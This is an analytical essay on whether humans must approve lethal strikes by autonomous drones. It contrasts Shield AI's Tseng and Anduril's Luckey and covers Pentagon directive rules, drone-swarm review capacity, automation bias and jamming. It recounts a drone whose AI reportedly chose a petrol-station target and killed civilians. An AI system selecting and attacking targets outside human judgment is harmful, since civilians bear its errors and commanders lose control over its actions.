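TechCrunch also brought up Luckey's co-founder Trae Stephens, who had said in 2023 that lethal decisions should have "an accountable, responsible party in the loop". The spokesperson said Stephens only meant that someone is accountable, and that a human need not always make the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation of Luckey's remarks, because it implies that a machine sometimes makes the decision.

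Luckey's later statements are closer to his talk than to Prior's version of it. At a TED event in April 2025, he said "I love killer robots," according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. He pointed out that people have used traps for thousands of years, that some missiles home in on radars, and that the Aegis system on American destroyers can fire by itself. In May 2025, he told CBS News that all Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human intervene. Later that year, he said on Fox News that killing was too serious for anything but the best available technology, as Thubron reported in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*.

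In May 2026 he told the Hoover Institution (2026) that people wrongly expect a fighter jet's AI to behave like ChatGPT. He said he could build software that responds exactly the same way every time, and that he would bet his life on its ability to tell a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat. He also told the audience not to trust him, because he makes billions selling weapons, and to ask the people in the military who use them.

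### Tseng's argument and its problems

Tseng argues that a person has to make the decision to kill because it is a moral decision and only a person can take responsibility for it. His second argument comes from his own experience, which he also uses to explain why he trusts the US military. He told Masters of Scale that for every Hellfire missile fired from a Predator, the military called off 25 missions because civilians might be hurt or nobody knew who was inside a building. If his estimate is roughly right, people decided against 96% of the possible strikes. An autonomous weapon would have to not strike for the same reasons, and its makers would have to anticipate those reasons.

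Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, makes a similar case from a worse experience. *We Shot the Wrong People* describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks AI might have helped by spotting contradictions in the reports, but he doesn't want it to make the decision. He says a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

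But his story supports the other side almost as well. He was a trained officer with good information and every reason to be careful, and he still got it wrong. Someone approving a strike from a drone's picture may have less information and only a few seconds to decide. A Modern War Institute article on lethal decisions argues that a human check at the last moment is the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors. If software made fewer mistakes than people, Tseng's rule would lead to more deaths, and he would have to explain why it was still worth keeping.

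He could rightly reply that responsibility matters even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because after a wrongful killing an army has to be able to ask somebody why he did it. But that doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says the law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. If an officer sends out a drone that he knows is bad at recognising targets, the army can hold him responsible for the result.

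The hard case is an officer who had good reason to trust a drone that then failed in a way nobody expected. He may be formally responsible, but he hardly decided to kill the people who died. This is probably the best reason to want a person to approve each attack.

### Luckey's argument and its problems

Luckey argues that armies will use force anyway, so the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", as he told CBS News. In his view, weapons that distinguish between targets kill fewer innocent people, and they may have to choose targets without a human when the enemy jams their communications link. He concludes that refusing to use them means killing more civilians or losing the war. At TED he called such a refusal "an abdication of responsibility".

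The land mine is a convenient comparison because an ordinary mine can't tell a bus from a tank, so almost any software would be an improvement. MacColl objected that more than 160 nations, including the United States, had agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. But the United States never joined the treaty that bans them, and the treaty doesn't cover the anti-vehicle mines in Luckey's example.

A better objection is that the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a drone whose strikes a person approves, or no strike at all. Better weapons can also make armies willing to use them in more places. A mine that spares 99 school buses out of 100 is a huge improvement, unless armies lay it on roads where they would never have laid an ordinary one.

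Luckey replies that in a large war there won't be one operator for each machine, and that an enemy who can jam the link between operator and machine will defeat any machine that depends on it. This is a good answer where the link has been lost, but it doesn't justify removing the human where the link still works.

It also matters whether the software can tell targets apart, because software that responds the same way every time will repeat its mistakes. A destroyer is an easy target to recognise. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but he thinks they can't replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, makes the related argument that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into many more settings than those where older, more limited autonomous systems are used.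 Aegis is therefore weak evidence of how a drone would perform in a city.

*Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) retells a New York Times report about a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian investigators and outside experts, people programmed the drone to fly to the area, and its AI reportedly chose what to attack. The software may have made a mistake, or its makers may have wanted it to hit petrol stations, but in either case the AI did not protect the civilians.

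### Where they disagree

Luckey accepts a human in the loop where that works, but objects to a rule that always requires one. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) says the designers of Anduril's Fury jet (the Air Force's YFQ-44A) want it to give human pilots more time to decide when and how to strike. Tseng sounds as if he would require a human in the loop, but "a human decision" could also mean one made hours earlier.

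Luckey is plainly comfortable with a human on the loop, since that is what his kill switch provides. Tseng has not said whether his principle would rule out a warship's gun firing automatically at incoming missiles.

A commander might authorise a strike in advance by sending a drone to hit any air-defence radar in one valley. Luckey would presumably allow this, because he defends missiles that do much the same. Tseng's Tomahawk did something similar at sea, and the drone would be carrying out its commander's intent, so Tseng might allow it too. Luckey said at TED that weapons have long been able to "act out our will autonomously", which is close to how Tseng describes his own systems.

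Their principles differ more clearly if a machine is better than people at deciding whom to attack. Luckey cares about results, so he would have a strong reason to let it decide. Tseng thinks the decision belongs to a human, so better results alone shouldn't change his mind. For example, the drone in the valley might find a missile launcher that is about to fire on a town, but that nobody has authorised the drone to attack. Under Tseng's principle, the drone must not attack on its own initiative. Under Luckey's, it could be allowed to, provided that somebody took responsibility for building and using a drone that behaves this way.

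Tseng and Luckey may not get to decide whether machines can choose to kill. Hivemind has flown Anduril's YFQ-44A, so one aircraft could combine Tseng's software with Luckey's hardware, and the Air Force would set the rules for attacks. Joe Lonsdale, an Anduril investor, told TechCrunch that companies like his "don't make the policy, and don't want to make the policy".

Tseng told War on the Rocks that Hivemind has also flown Ukrainian one-way attack drones. When Masters of Scale asked how closely he monitors the use of his technology, he said allied customers can choose not to share what happens on a mission. Shield AI may therefore not know whether its customers follow its policy that a human always decides whether to use lethal force.

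## Can a human keep the decision when the drones are many and the radio link is cut?

If the radio links worked, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people could approve every attack by a million drones, and a large military has that many people. But if jamming cuts the link before a drone finds its target, nobody can approve or stop the attack, so a commander must either authorise attacks in advance or give them up. US policy allows advance authorisation, so it matches Tseng's principle only on the loosest reading of "a human decision".

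### What the Pentagon's rules require

Tseng appeals to Directive 3000.09, a policy that dates from 2012. Its revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", require a person to approve each attack, or ban fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who was responsible for the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

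The directive makes some weapons harder to approve. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group such as a particular formation of tanks, from autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to be a specific group, so the drone that hunts radars in one valley counts as autonomous.

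Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. They check that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that otherwise it will stop or ask an operator. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision doesn't need this review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, such as a V-BAT that only looks for targets, or to mines, such as Luckey's land mine.

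Outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding or a formality, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Officials also describe the policy misleadingly, so Tseng's account of it is no worse than the Pentagon's. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official who claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack "without further intervention by an operator".

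He also cites NATO and says that even adversaries "have claimed" to want human control. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for human responsibility and accountability, but don't require a person to make each decision to kill. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody could switch off once they had started, which excludes nearly everything anyone is building.

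Russia's practice is harder to judge. CSIS's 2026 analysis, *Defining Autonomy*, states both that no one has fielded a drone that does everything itself and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Given these conflicting statements, "claimed" was a sensible word to use.

### Does no one want fully autonomous weapons?

Tseng told MacColl in 2024 that a change in the American position was "a crazy hypothetical". On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. In late August, Duncan (2026) reported in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the Pentagon was still working on the update. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

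The rewrite could turn out stricter or looser. CSIS wants it to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones, because the choice of target increasingly happens there. That would matter to companies like Shield AI, whose software coordinates teams of aircraft. In a letter, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and doubted that 90 days was enough to study the risks. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an accident, hoping the host country would then close its bases to American forces.

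The Pentagon is setting up a command to use these systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. The mission statement she quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, but would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would require people to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and require records of how the weapon selected its targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear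 weapon.

The Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from two Democrats, so human responsibility has support in both parties. But the committee rejected the strictest limits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed, and NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't explain what human judgment would involve. The Pentagon office that would check whether these weapons work as expected also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

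At UN talks in 2026, Duncan reports, a US official went further, arguing that "human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed" and warning against a standard that "stigmatizes innovation". This position is much closer to Luckey's than to Tseng's. In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a ban and said the idea of robots taking human lives was "morally repugnant". According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, about 130 countries have supported a binding agreement in some form, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not.

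Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

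This shows that the Pentagon would rather punish a supplier than promise not to put Claude in such a weapon, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon had plans to do so. Anthropic didn't take Tseng's position either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. He objected that current models weren't reliable enough, an objection that better models could remove.

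Some people openly want these weapons. Duncan profiles Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation builds humanlike robots and says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract. Pathak imagines armed robots acting with less human involvement when they have less than a minute to save lives.

"No one wants that" is therefore false if it refers to weapons that select their own targets. Congress seems to want a human to be responsible for these weapons, but not necessarily to approve each attack.

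### One person and a million drones

Tseng's estimate of how many drones one person can command has grown quickly. In The War Zone interview, he said "a hundred, a thousand, maybe ten thousand". By September 2024 his estimate was a million, and he said there was no technological limit on how much one person could command.

That may be true of commanding. A general can command 100,000 soldiers because the soldiers make most of the decisions themselves. If a person must make every decision to kill, the number of decisions matters more than the number of drones.

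If 1% of a million drones each found a target in the same hour, people would have 10,000 decisions to make, or about 2.8 a second. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 83 hours. Finishing within the hour would take about 83 people working without pause.

Eighty-three people is not many, and 500 could keep up even if the drones found all 10,000 targets in the first ten minutes. In Ukraine, by contrast, CSIS counts three to six people for one small drone hitting one target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Autonomous flight removes most of that work but leaves the decision to attack, which Tseng says should stay human. An army with the money for a million drones could surely pay 500 people to approve their attacks.

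The weak part of the calculation is the 30 seconds allowed for each decision. Tseng told Masters of Scale that on every Predator mission, intelligence and imagery analysts assessed the risk to civilians and the chance that the target was really the enemy. If three analysts spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 targets, the work would take 5,000 people for that hour. That is roughly the crew of an aircraft carrier, the ship whose job Tseng wants drones to take over, so even careful review is feasible. But a missile launcher may fire or drive away in ten minutes, so there will be pressure to decide faster.

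Experiments suggest that people can't supervise many weapons at once, even when the weapons fly themselves. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles each to new targets in flight. People performed clearly worse with 16. The paper also suggested that performance drops noticeably when people are busy more than about 70% of the time. On that basis, about 120 reviewers would be needed rather than 83. Better software could let each person supervise more weapons, but 16 is far below a million.

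Reviewers may also stop really deciding, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly. This tendency is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Those people missed problems that the aid failed to mention, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board, after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had very little time to question the classification.

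Someone who makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 120 an hour. If the software was right about the first hundred, looking hard at the next one takes unusual discipline. One way to check whether reviewers are still thinking is to track how often they refuse. By Tseng's own figures, 25 missions were called off for every strike, so refusal was the normal answer. Drones looking for warships should produce far fewer refusals than Predators over villages, but if reviewers almost never refuse, their approval means little.

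### When nobody can reach the drone

A human needs a working radio link to approve an attack or call one off. When jamming cuts the link, the drone can attack only if somebody authorised the attack beforehand.

A human can keep the decision if the link is cut after they have chosen the target. Albergotti (2025), in *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold*, describes drones that a person flies remotely, then switches to autonomous mode after identifying a target. Transformer gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine that completes an attack by itself once a human has picked the target. This is a good compromise where the link lasts long enough for someone to see the target, but it doesn't help Tseng's drones over Taiwan if they have to cross a hundred kilometres of jamming before they find one.

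If the radio link is cut, the commander has to decide beforehand, with older information. Suppose he authorises attacks on air-defence radars in the valley from midnight, and at one o'clock an ambulance stops beside one of the radars. An officer watching live video could wait ten minutes. The drone will wait only if its designers planned for ambulances and its camera recognises this one in the dark.

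Tseng's 25 cancelled missions weaken his argument most here. If people refused the same proportion of attacks on the 10,000 targets, they would approve about 385 and refuse about 9,615. Albergotti asks where to draw the line between a weapon that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99.9999% of the time. If drones held back from 90% of the attacks people would refuse, they would still make about 960 of them, more than twice the number people would approve. At 99.9999%, they would almost certainly make none.

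The proportion would be very different for an invasion fleet. Predators often hunted individuals who lived among civilians, while a landing ship in the Taiwan Strait is large, far from houses and plainly military. A commander can authorise attacks much more safely in advance by limiting them to a small area, a short period and a kind of target that civilians don't own. The case for autonomous attack is therefore fairly strong at sea. It is weak in a town, even when the radio link is jammed, because jamming doesn't reduce the risk to civilians.

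The directive handles a lost link sensibly. A weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits must stop or get an operator's input, so if it has no link, it must stop. The Senate draft is harder to fit with Tseng's plans. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, enable manual control and send their controllers enough data to monitor them. A strict reading would forbid an armed drone from attacking while jammed. A looser reading would require these features only when the link works, so the law would have no effect during jamming, when people most need it.

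### Does responsibility only move?

Horowitz gives the best reply to these worries. He told Duncan that under Pentagon policy, the final moment at which a person is responsible may shift, but "human responsibility never goes away". He thinks the military would use advanced autonomous weapons where commanders had already decided to use force and had legal clearance.

He is right that deciding early is not new. A gun crew can't call back a shell, and someone may walk into the target area while the shell is in the air. We still say that people, not the shell, made the decision. Armies deal with the delay by holding the people who fire responsible for what they could reasonably have expected, and they can hold a commander who sends out drones to the same standard.

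But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while the commander of an autonomous drone may not know which target it will attack, or even whether there is a target. If he sends thousands of drones with one order, he can be responsible for thousands of attacks without having thought about any of them. The army will know whom to blame, but nobody will have judged whether to attack the particular people the drones hit. Guterres objects to this when he says that some decisions "must remain forever human".

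Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian engineer who led his robotics company into the campaign against these weapons, made the more practical objection to Duncan that AI systems "fail in unexpected ways". If so, the hard case for Horowitz, in which an officer had good reason to trust a drone that then failed, could be common. Good testing, which the directive requires, would help a lot.

Horowitz doesn't think Pentagon policy is enough. He told NOTUS that it could be useful for Congress to pass a law protecting "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

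### What happens after the sale

Shield AI earns most of its revenue abroad, but the directive applies only to the US Defense Department. Under it, foreign sales go through the usual export checks, but buyers don't have to adopt its rules on human judgment. A foreign army could therefore buy the same software as the Pentagon and use it under much weaker limits.

Since customers may withhold their mission data, Tseng pointed on Masters of Scale to the State Department, which governs exports. He admitted that not all the buying countries share America's values, laws or justice systems, but he thinks it is better for them to work with the United States, which can influence them over time, than with China, Russia or Iran. He said he had never totally disagreed with the State Department about a customer, and that if a large difference arose, "it's something we could take a look at".

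He said he had been part of the US military and "absolutely" trusts it. He accepted that it had made mistakes, but said it had had a thousand times as many successes.

This is a reasonable argument for selling to allies, but it gives outsiders no assurance about how those allies use what they buy. Shield AI can say which governments it sells to and what it designed the software to do, but without mission data it can't say whether a person approved a particular attack.

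Shield AI may also be losing power over its American customer. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling AI models without approval. If that rule covers Hivemind, Shield AI would need approval to switch off its software, even to enforce its own policy.

Shield AI could do more before a sale. It could require customers to record every attack and let an independent inspector see the records, even if the company never sees them. It could also sell a version of Hivemind that won't release a weapon until a person approves the target. That would turn Tseng's principle into a feature that a customer could test. But such a drone couldn't choose a target and attack it after losing its link, and customers buy Hivemind largely because it keeps working without one.
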